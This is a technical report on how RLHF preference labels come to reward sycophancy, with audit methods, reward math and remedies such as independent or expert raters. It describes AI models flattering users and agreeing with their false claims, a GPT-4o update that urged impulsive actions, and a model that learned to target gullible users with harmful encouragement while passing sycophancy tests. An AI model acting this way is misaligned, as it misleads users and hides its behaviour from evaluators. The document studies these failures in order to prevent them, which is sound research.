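# Expert Raters, Verification Tools and Reference Answers as Remedies for Preference Labels That Reward Sycophancy

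## How an agreeable wrong answer earns a reward

Sycophancy in a chat model means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the situation call for correction. Part of it comes from how developers train these models. Raters compare pairs of responses and pick the one they think is better, and training pushes the model towards the kind of response they picked. When raters pick an agreeable response that is wrong, training pushes the model towards responses like it. To prevent this, developers can change who does the rating (someone other than the user, or an expert in the subject) or how they do it (with more time, with fact-checking tools, or against an answer fixed in advance).

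### One comparison

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. One response tells the user they are basically right, because an inactive body gradually converts muscle into fat. Another says no, and explains that a person who eats too little may lose some muscle as the body breaks down protein, but the muscle does not become fat. The example comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). A *mixed pair* is a comparison like this one, between a response that agrees with a user's false claim and one that corrects it.

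A rater reads both responses and picks one. The record of that choice is a *preference label*. The *agreement win rate*, which any remedy has to lower, is the share of mixed pairs in which the label favours the agreeing response.

The label then enters a fairly standard training procedure, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores a response to a given prompt. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure, called RLHF, is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Developers also train on worked examples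 and on tasks where a program can check the answer, and they increasingly use *AI graders*, language models that label or score responses in place of a human rater. But Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so the quality of those labels still matters.

The three steps give the reward model two texts and a record of which one won, but no facts about muscle. If the agreeing text wins often enough across many such pairs, agreement itself comes to predict a high score.

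### Two ways to get the label wrong

A rater can favour the wrong answer about muscle for two reasons. The rater may not see that it is wrong, which is a *detection error*, or may like agreement or support whatever the facts, which is *approval bias*. A rater who shares the user's misconception makes a detection error, because they are choosing the answer they believe, though this can look like a taste for agreement.

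*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the classic evidence for detection error. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write a persuasive defence and a helpful refutation of each. To make the defence as convincing as possible, they sampled 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers then judged each pair without checking outside sources, as instructed. The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the defences were not flattering them. They tended to prefer the refutation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The misconceptions ranged from "climate change is a hoax" in the easiest group to the belief that the sun looks yellow from space in the hardest. The text came from a version of Claude 1.3, which has since been superseded, so the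 exact rates are out of date, but the dependence on difficulty should carry over.

To study approval bias, the same researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 mark how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those differences. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, with truthfulness and the other features held equal. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win, but no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

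In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four different sets of instructions, ranging from an "objective" assistant told to put accuracy ahead of agreement to a heavily sycophantic one. When a simulated user pushed back on factual questions, the objective version kept 81.9% accuracy, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the heavily sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet participants who used the assistants found the objective one less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. In one of the two studies, 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day working week, which have no plain factual answer, so a failure to spot errors is a poor explanation for their preference. Participants rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the default, which looks more like a penalty for contradicting people than a bonus for extra flattery, though the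 default was already quite sycophantic.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen AI gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports a clear preference for unconditional validation. In both studies, users judged an assistant that was talking to them, and a paid rater reading someone else's conversation may well be less drawn to sycophantic answers.

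Each of the five remedies has a natural target:

- A *third-party rater* judges a response to another person's prompt. This should weaken approval bias, since the correction contradicts somebody else. It also removes one source of detection error, because the user who typed the misconception is the person most likely to believe it. (Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from prompt authors yield more sycophantic models.)
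- A *domain expert* has professional training in the subject of the item. That addresses detection error. A medical degree doesn't obviously make anyone indifferent to a warm tone.
- More time per item also addresses detection error, and only where the rater could find the mistake by thinking or reading longer.
- Fact-checking tools address detection error, including the case where the rater shares the misconception, provided the rater thinks to check.
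- A *reference answer* is an answer or set of criteria that someone fixes in advance and a grader then compares with the response. It addresses both causes. It supplies the missing fact, and it replaces the question of which response is better with the question of which one matches.

Replacing the human with an AI grader does not by itself remove approval bias, because the grading instructions can introduce it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) chose values such as supportiveness and social harmony because they were likely to lead a grader to reward agreement. They trained a small model against grading criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them.

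Labellers may also have no written rule against sycophancy, since Lambert observes that developers often don't think to include it in the criteria they give them. A preference label records only which answer the labeller chose, so both kinds of error enter training in the same form.

### From labels to reward

Shapira and colleagues work out what happens to such labels in an idealised version of RLHF. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption behind reward models. It makes the probability that raters prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

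$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Turned around, this gives the reward difference that explains a given win rate:

$$r(y) - r(y') = \ln \frac{P(y \succ y')}{1 - P(y \succ y')}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of winning. If raters favour $y$ 60 to 40, its reward is higher by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. An even split gives a difference of zero, and 40 to 60 gives about −0.41.

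Now take a prompt $x$ that contains a false claim. Let $y_1$ stand for a response that agrees with the claim and $y_0$ for one that corrects it, each drawn in proportion to how often the starting model produces it. The *mixed-pair bias statistic* is the average log-odds that agreement wins:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, then $B(x)$ equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. So a positive $B(x)$ means that agreeing responses to prompt $x$ get a higher reward on average.

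They warn against inferring the sign of $B(x)$ from the agreement win rate. An average of log-odds gives great weight to lopsided comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are persuasive and win 60% of their comparisons, while one in ten is so crude that it wins only 1%. Agreement then wins about 54% of the time overall, but the crude responses have log-odds of about −4.6, which lowers the average to roughly −0.09. The average reward gap therefore favours correction even though raters choose agreement more often than not.

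### From reward to behaviour

The last step is to train the language model against the reward. In the standard setup it maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number $\beta$, the optimisation strength, controls how light that penalty is. The exact solution reweights the starting model's own responses:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}$$

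A response's probability increases exponentially with its reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that even a small reward gap can therefore shift a lot of probability when $\beta$ is large.

From this formula Shapira and colleagues derive their main result. Write $A = 1$ for a response that agrees with the false claim and $A = 0$ for one that doesn't. Then the change in the agreement rate is

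$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

with both quantities taken over the starting model's responses. Training raises agreement exactly when agreement and the exponentiated reward are positively correlated under the starting model. When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately $\beta$ times the covariance of agreement with the reward itself, and its sign is the sign of the average reward gap. A similar result holds for best-of-N selection, where a developer samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. There a larger N plays the part of a larger $\beta$.

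Suppose all agreeing responses to a prompt share one reward and all correcting responses share another, so that the win rate and the average log-odds always favour the same side. The starting model agrees with the false claim 30% of the time, odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If raters favour agreement 60 to 40, training multiplies these odds by $1.5^\beta$. At strength $\beta = 5$ the multiplier is about 7.6, so the odds rise to about 3.25 and the trained model agrees about 76% of the time. If raters had split 40 to 60 instead, training would divide the odds by 7.6, and agreement would fall to about 5%.

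| Agreement win rate in the labels | Reward gap | Agreement after training, strength 1 | Agreement after training, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.41 | 39% | 76% |
| 55% | +0.20 | 34% | 54% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 26% | 14% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 22% | 5% |

A remedy that lowers the win rate from 60% to 55% still leaves the trained model agreeing with the false claim 54% of the time, up from 30% before training. An evaluation of the labels might well count this remedy as a success, because it removes half of the excess over 50%. But a remedy has to bring the win rate below 50% for training to reduce sycophancy. If the rate stays above 50%, training makes the model more sycophantic than it was, though less so than it would have without the remedy.

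Moving $B(x)$ just past zero may not be enough either, because a real reward model reproduces the raters' preferences imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues bound how far this error can move the average reward gap away from $B(x)$. If all the win probabilities on mixed pairs, both the raters' and the reward model's, lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model is off by two percentage points on average, the bound allows a discrepancy of about 0.22 in log-odds. Under the equal-reward assumption, the agreeable answer's win rate would then have to be below roughly 44.5% to guarantee that the reward favours correction. This is a worst case, but it is a reason to aim well past zero.

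In the case with a few crude flatterers, agreement can rise even though the average is negative. If the correcting responses all receive the same reward and agreement starts at 30%, very weak optimisation lowers agreement slightly. At strength 5, the crude responses have almost disappeared, the persuasive ones have become more common, and agreement is about 75%. The paper cautions more generally that strong optimisation depends on the highest-scoring responses in each group, so a small number of them can reverse the direction that the averages predict. For someone designing a labelling process, the most important mixed pairs are therefore those with a well-written agreeing response, since catching clumsy flattery improves the average but has little effect on the trained model.

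The result also depends on the starting model. Under the same 60-to-40 labels and strength 5, a model that initially agrees with the false claim only 1% of the time ends up agreeing about 7% of the time. This kind of training reweights what the model already tends to produce, so a bad reward leads to fewer wrong answers if the model reliably corrected the claim before training.

### Where real training departs from the formula

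The theorems assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and results in practice are less consistent. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy decreased when they selected responses using the reward model behind Claude 2, while some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues found a positive average gap, the condition for amplification, on roughly 30–40% of the prompts they tested with public reward models.

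Human labels don't always favour agreement either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how far responses in three preference datasets validated the user. Raters preferred the more validating response more often than the less validating one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points of comparisons, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. On false moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators across five countries. These figures compare degrees of validation and aren't the rates at which agreement beat disagreement, but they suggest that whether raters favour validation depends on who they are and what task they are given.

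Shapira and colleagues also raise a difficulty that the formula leaves out. They treat each prompt separately, with a reward model flexible enough to learn a different rule for each. Under that assumption, only mixed pairs can bias the reward on a false claim. But a real reward model has to generalise across prompts. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly reward agreement most of the time. Even if every label is correct, the reward model may then learn a broad link between agreement and reward and apply it to users who are wrong.

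*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in OLMo 3, an open model. Its developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. When a user pushed back on a correct answer, the 7-billion-parameter version abandoned it 12% of the time before this stage and 32% of the time after it, even though the training pairs contained no overt examples of the behaviour.

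In about half of the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred response and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to cave in to pushback. Training on those pairs alone produced a model that caved in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels reduced this to 0.6%. The trained model had apparently learned the differences between the two models, including a trait that no individual pair displayed. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had only weak effects.

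Those labels came from a rule (the larger model wins), so the result doesn't translate directly to human raters. But raters who pick the better-written response will often pick the more capable model's response, and in this study the more capable models were often more sycophantic. Pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as judge, produced less than half the increase. So it makes sense to vary which models write the responses, even when the raters get every mixed pair right.

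## Measuring whether a set of labels rewards agreement

To tell whether a preference dataset rewards sycophancy, an auditor needs to know how often the more agreeable of two responses wins when the user is wrong. The win rate across all comparisons also depends on how often users are right, and a rater who prefers agreement with a true claim is doing the job properly. Suppose 800 of 1,000 comparisons come from users who are right and 200 from users who are wrong, and raters pick the accurate response 70% of the time in both groups. Agreement then wins 560 comparisons in the first group and 60 in the second, or 62% overall, which makes the dataset look sycophantic. If users were right in only 200 of the comparisons, the same raters would favor agreement 38% of the time and look contrarian. In both datasets, agreement wins 30% of the comparisons where the user is wrong.

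### The audit, step by step

The procedure below mostly follows the one that Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a team at Meta, applied to three public datasets.

1. Draw a random sample of comparisons and keep those whose prompt contains a claim. It can be about the world, another person's conduct, the user's own character or work, or the AI itself. Claims can be implicit: someone who asks how vaccines cause autism has assumed that they do.
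2. Mark whether each claim is valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable, before looking at the label. "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid. "Remote work is more productive" is contested, because informed people disagree. "My boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable.
3. Score how far each response agrees. The Meta team's scale runs from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation, with clarifying questions, neutral replies and omissions in between.
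4. Compare the scores with the labels, separately for each type of claim. On invalid claims, take the pairs in which one response agrees and the other corrects, and compute the agreement win rate. On valid claims, compute how often a response that wrongly disputes the claim wins.

In practice, the second step needs finer distinctions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have separate categories for claims that are partly valid, claims that are unsupported but not refuted (such as that turmeric cures arthritis), and claims of faith or value. They also separate ordinary unverifiable claims from those that suggest distorted thinking, such as a belief that large groups are coordinating against the user. A good response can take the boss's yelling at face value, but it shouldn't accept that large groups are coordinating against the user.

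The third step has to detect agreement even without a phrase like "you're right". One of the example responses to the vaccine question describes the science as "complex and still debated", which counts as agreement because it leaves the false premise unchallenged.

Many moral disputes have no agreed answer to check labels against. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models side with whoever is asking, by presenting the same dispute from both sides. It took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all cases in which commenters had sided with the poster, and used GPT-4o to retell each one from the other party's point of view. On average, the 11 models tested told both parties they did nothing wrong in 48% of cases. The same design should work for labels. An auditor could show raters an affirming and a critical response to each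 version, using different raters for the two versions, and count how often the affirming response wins both times. If raters chose at random, this would happen 25% of the time.

### How far to trust an AI grader

Marking tens of thousands of claims by hand is impractical, so the Meta team used an AI grader for the second and third steps. They checked it against 299 responses that three authors had labelled, and it matched the majority view on 92% of them. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where most of the humans did not.

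They also repeated the audit with two other models as graders. The default grader flagged 42% of responses for inappropriate agreement, and the most lenient one flagged 31%. Any two graders agreed only 54–61% of the time on which of two responses was more validating, or whether they tied. But all three graders agreed on which way each dataset leaned overall. An AI grader therefore seems good enough to estimate how a dataset leans, but a poor basis for deleting individual labels.

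False alarms can also shift the win rate. Suppose the user was right in 15% of the pairs an auditor treats as mixed, and agreement wins 75% of those. If agreement wins 45% of the truly mixed pairs, the auditor will measure 0.85 × 45% + 0.15 × 75%, or 49.5%, and the labels will look neutral when they favour correction. To correct the result, the auditor can have people check a few hundred of the supposed mixed pairs to estimate the false-alarm rate, then solve the same equation for the true win rate.

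An AI grader can also miss false claims, and that error is harder to correct. When the grader marks a false claim as valid, the mixed pair drops out of the count. The grader may well miss the same misconceptions that fool the raters, so an audit that relies on it could understate detection error.

### What audits of public datasets have found

The regression by Sharma and colleagues used the part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4's verdict on each feature, such as truthfulness, became a number $\phi_i$: +1 if it favoured response A, −1 if it favoured B, and 0 for a tie. The statistical model then gave each of the 23 features a weight $\alpha_i$:

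$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

The fitted model predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset. The researchers refitted it six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and also tried hiding individual features. In some of these checks, an authoritative tone predicted choices better than matching the user's beliefs did.

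Wrong answers can lose even when the weight on agreement is positive. In a mixed pair the agreeing response is the less truthful one, so the sum contains $\alpha_{\text{agree}} - \alpha_{\text{truth}}$. If agreement and truthfulness each moved the probability of winning by six points, about the most that any feature did, they would cancel, and the agreeing response would win half the time, other features being equal.

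The regression also gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, because GPT-4 judged which response matched the user's beliefs but not whether those beliefs were true. The weight could therefore be positive even if raters reward agreement only when the user is right.

The preference-data analysis in *ELEPHANT* has the same gap. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether responses validated the user's feelings or perspective, gave indirect advice, or accepted the user's framing without question. In 1,445 advice queries from three preference datasets, 38% of preferred responses and 33% of rejected ones were validating, while 58% and 54% were indirect. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the figures were 5% and 4% for validation and 47% and 41% for indirectness. Acceptance of the user's framing, the behaviour closest to leaving a false premise uncorrected, did not differ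 significantly between preferred and rejected responses in either sample. Validation and tentative advice can both be appropriate, so these results are better evidence that raters slightly prefer a gentle manner than that they reward errors.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did mark validity. They drew up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept about 41,800 that contained a claim. They found gaps of at most 10.6 percentage points in favour of the more validating response. These gaps look small partly because the two responses were often equally validating, as in 40% of the HH-RLHF comparisons and 70% of those from Community Alignment.

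Excluding ties, the more validating response won 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, close to the 56% that the regression on the same dataset gives for its strongest features. The two papers therefore roughly agree on the size of the effect, although one is usually read as evidence that raters reward sycophancy and the other is presented as a correction to that view.

The same calculation works for the comparisons that matter most. The Meta team counted how often exactly one of the two responses agreed inappropriately, and how often exactly one inappropriately disputed the user's claim. Their percentages imply these win rates:

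| Dataset | More validating response | Response that wrongly agrees | Response that wrongly disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 52% | 50% | 39% |

The middle column is close to an agreement win rate, and it is less reassuring than the paper's description. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe preferred responses as only slightly more likely to agree inappropriately, with gaps of +2.3 points in HH-RLHF and +2.0 in Chatbot Arena. But in 80–85% of those comparisons, both responses or neither had the fault, so the rater's choice could not favour or penalise it. In the rest, raters picked the wrongly agreeing response more than half the time in both datasets. On the idealised account of training, any rate above 50% is enough to make a model more sycophantic.

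HH-RLHF has about 2,700 such pairs and Chatbot Arena has about 2,500, so sampling error is only around two points. Other problems are more serious. The response without the fault did not always correct the user, since it might have asked a question or stayed neutral. The two responses also differed in other ways, especially in Chatbot Arena, where different models usually wrote them. Prompts contained 2 to 2.5 claims on average, so a response that was wrong about one could have been better on the rest. The grader's false alarms could also account for part of the excess over 50%. These percentages are a reason to run a controlled test, but they don't establish what it would find.

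### Finding where the fault is concentrated

The overall gaps hide large differences between types of claim. The table shows how often the more validating response was preferred minus how often the less validating one was, in percentage points.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
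| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for validation is on valid claims, where it is harmless, but in Chatbot Arena the largest gap is on invalid moral claims. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the preference reversed slightly, to −3.5 points. The stakes of the claim had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

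An acceptable average can therefore hide a serious fault. Suppose there are 8,000 factual mixed pairs with an agreement win rate of 46% and 2,000 moral ones with a rate of 62%. The overall rate is 49.2%, just under 50%. But a reward model that can distinguish moral prompts from factual ones will still learn to favour agreement in moral disputes, despite the good labels on factual prompts. Sending only the moral pairs to a slower and more expensive process would address most of the problem, and they make up only a fifth of the total.

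Gaps measured in small categories can be unreliable, though. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the margin of error on a gap is about ±14 points. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, invalid factual claims showed a gap of +10.1 points, which is surprising because the dataset is nearly neutral overall. That gap is based on 375 comparisons but only about 125 separate decisions, since each four-way choice in the dataset yields three comparisons. A designer who looks at twenty categories will probably find one or two that look bad by chance, so it makes sense to confirm any finding on a fresh sample before paying for a remedy.

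The audit can also help separate the two causes of a wrong label. After the raters finish, the auditor asks them whether the claims in the prompts were true. A rater who chose the agreeing response because they believed the claim made a detection error, while one who chose it knowing the claim was false showed approval bias.

### Auditing the reward model

A developer can run a similar test on the reward model without collecting new human labels. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user also made a mistaken suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with public reward models and compared the average scores of the two groups.

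Agreement had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, slightly more often after challenges than after suggestions. This figure is a share of prompts, not a win rate for agreement.

The measurement seems to predict behaviour. The researchers applied best-of-N selection to a separate model. On prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, a larger N made the selected response more likely to agree with the user, and on other prompts it made agreement less likely.

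The three reward models had only 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and developers often use much larger ones. Shapira and colleagues also point out a confound, which is that instructions to support the user tend to produce an encouraging style, and a reward model may be rewarding that style rather than the agreement. The study did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the prompts are also odd, such as one that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't really a false belief. It is therefore worth checking the validity of prompts by hand, even on an established benchmark.

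A positive reward gap can come from mislabelled mixed pairs, or from a reward model that has generalised too broadly from correct labels. Running both audits separates these cases. If the labels favour correction on false claims and the reward model still favours agreement, hiring better raters is unlikely to close the gap.

### Testing a remedy

Researchers can test whether a new labelling process is better by having raters label the same mixed pairs under the old and new processes, then comparing the agreement win rates. Raters should be assigned to the two processes at random, and no rater should see the same pair twice.

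Collecting test items from existing data is slow. In Chatbot Arena, about one in five comparisons containing a claim had exactly one response that agreed inappropriately, so collecting 350 such comparisons would mean grading nearly 1,800. Writing pairs for the test is quicker, but the two responses should match in length and warmth, or the test will partly measure preferences about style. The agreeing responses should also be persuasive, because training amplifies persuasive agreement most.

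The number of pairs depends on the size of the improvement. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the agreement win rates under the old and new processes, the usual approximation for each arm of the experiment is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the conventional 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so an experiment of this size would detect a real improvement four times in five. For a fall from 40% to 30%, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45 and the denominator is 0.01, so $n$ is about 350 independent mixed pairs per arm. A fall from 60% to 55% would need about 1,530.

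A remedy has to bring the rate below 50%, so detecting a fall is not enough. If the true rate under the new process is 45%, it takes about 780 pairs to show with the same power that the rate is below 50%.

The formula treats the two sets of labels as unrelated. Labelling the same pairs under both processes usually requires fewer items, because a pair that raters get wrong under both processes affects both rates equally. The number required then depends on how many labels change. If 15% of pairs switch from agreement to correction and 5% switch the other way, the rate falls by ten points, and about 155 pairs, each labelled under both processes, are enough. If the two sets of labels are in fact unrelated, the requirement returns to about 360. Since the overlap isn't known in advance, 350 pairs is a sensible number to plan for.

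The 350 pairs must be independent, however. Pairs built on the same misconception tend to produce similar results, as do repeated ratings of one pair. With groups of size $m$ and a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the required number is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 2.2, which raises the requirement to about 770 pairs per arm.

### Valid claims as controls

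Raters who know that the developer is worried about sycophancy may start to favour whichever response contradicts the user. On mixed pairs this looks like an improvement. The developer can detect it by randomly mixing in control pairs in which the user's claim is true, one response confirms it and the other plausibly disputes it. There need to be enough control pairs that raters can't assume the user is wrong.

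Here are two imaginary remedies that would look identical in a test with mixed pairs alone:

| Process | Correct on false claims | Correct on true claims | Correct overall, if 80% of users are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| Remedy A | 70% | 85% | 82% |
| Remedy B | 70% | 75% | 74% |

Both remedies lower the agreement win rate from 40% to 30%. Remedy B only makes raters more contrary, and with this mix of users it makes the labels less accurate.

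The controls can need more items than the mixed pairs. If raters choose correctly on 75% of true claims, ruling out a drop of more than ten points takes about 230 control pairs per arm, and ruling out a drop of more than five takes about 930 (at 80% power, with a one-sided 5% test). If 80% of users are right, a 2.5-point loss on true claims cancels a ten-point gain on false ones. Ruling out a loss of that size would take about 3,700 control pairs per arm.

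## Having someone other than the user rate

The simplest change to a labelling process is to have someone other than the person who wrote the prompt rate the responses. One reason to do this is the evidence that people rate a response more highly when it takes their side.

### What users reward

The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two experiments. In one, 804 people each read and imagined having written a Reddit post about a dispute in which commenters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, people who got a response that took their side rated its quality about 9% higher, and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher, than people who got one that didn't.

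The live experiment is weaker evidence of user error than it looks. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's conduct as unjustified whatever had happened, so some users were presumably right to dislike it. The Reddit disputes are better evidence because the critical response there matched the commenters' verdict.

A 9% gap may be enough to matter. In the live experiment it was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, and the published margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normal, a random rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. The participants never compared two responses, so this isn't the rate at which they would choose the sycophantic one. But if their choices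 followed the same pattern, preference labels would favor the sycophantic response well over half the time.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed the model's use of memory and fresher data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the votes.

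Before the launch, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The testers worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers were in effect third-party raters, and they noticed something that the users' votes did not show. But nobody had given them a specific test for sycophancy, so their only evidence against the favourable numbers was an impression.

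In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on votes from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist. Gullible users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy did not change.

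The users were language models and the trained model is now old, so the exact rates matter less than the mechanism. When users rate responses, their messages contain information about the rater that the model can learn to exploit. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about an outside annotator, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Suppose 2% of raters are gullible and the developer assigns raters to conversations at random. Raters would then approve harmful encouragement of a gullible user about 2% of the time, whereas the user would approve it nearly every time.

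### The conjecture about prompt authors

Users may also be poor raters because someone who types a misconception usually believes it. Shapira and colleagues use the term "self-agreement" for the resulting bias towards responses that match the rater's own belief. They conjecture that labels from the people who wrote the prompts therefore produce more sycophantic reward models and chat models than labels from independent raters.

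The size of the difference should depend on how common the misconception is. Suppose people who hold it choose the agreeing response 75% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that response 35% of the time. If every author holds the misconception, author labels give an agreement win rate of 75%. If a share $q$ of independent raters hold it, their labels give

$$0.75q + 0.35(1 - q)$$

This is 39% when one rater in ten holds the misconception and 55% when half of them do. It rises above 50% when $q$ exceeds 37.5%. With these invented figures, independent raters are always better than authors, but they still aren't good enough on a popular myth. They should help most with private errors, such as a user's misreading of their own tenancy agreement.

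Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture, and no published experiment seems to. Existing datasets can't settle it either. The annotators behind HH-RLHF chatted with the model themselves, as Williams and colleagues note, and Chatbot Arena users vote on responses to their own prompts. The regression that found a reward for matching the user's beliefs used HH-RLHF, so it mostly describes people rating agreement with themselves. The preferences in Community Alignment favor validation much less, but the dataset also differs in its annotators, their countries and the form of the choice, so the contrast isn't evidence about the effect of who wrote the prompts.

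A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask people to write questions that mention something they believe, keep the questions where the belief is false, and generate an agreeing and a correcting response to each. Each question's writer and a stranger would then label the same pair of responses. Including some strangers who hold the same misconception would help. If these strangers choose the agreeing response as often as the writers do, the shared belief explains the writers' labels. If the writers choose it more often, the difference is probably due to approval bias.

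### What independent raters still get wrong

Sharma and colleagues had crowd workers choose between a persuasive defence and a correction of each of 266 misconceptions. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The workers were already third parties, but they still chose the correction less often for the harder misconceptions.

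The decline looks like detection error, because workers without internet access had to recognise well-argued falsehoods from memory. Changing the rater doesn't fix this unless the new rater knows more.

The decline may be somewhat exaggerated, though. Sharma and colleagues warn that some of their "misconceptions" may be true. One in the second-hardest group, that daylight saving time leads to spikes in heart attacks and car crashes, is at least arguable. If several of the harder items are like this, some workers who seemed to fall for the defence were right. The difficulty scale is also rough, since Claude 2 gave 76% of the items less than a 1% chance of being true.

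The experiment also made the raters' task easier by showing them only corrections that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model behind Claude 2 usually scored the persuasive defence below an explained correction, but 95% of the time it scored the defence above a bare one, such as "I don't think that's right". A dataset full of brief, unexplained corrections could have a much higher agreement win rate, even with independent raters.

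Hiring more raters per item and taking a majority vote improves the labels when most raters recognize the user's misconception, but makes them worse when most raters share it. If five raters judge a pair independently and each has a 30% chance of choosing the response that agrees with the user, a majority chooses it only 16% of the time. If each has a 55% chance, because most people share the misconception, a majority chooses it 59% of the time.

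### Instructions, and hiding the user's view

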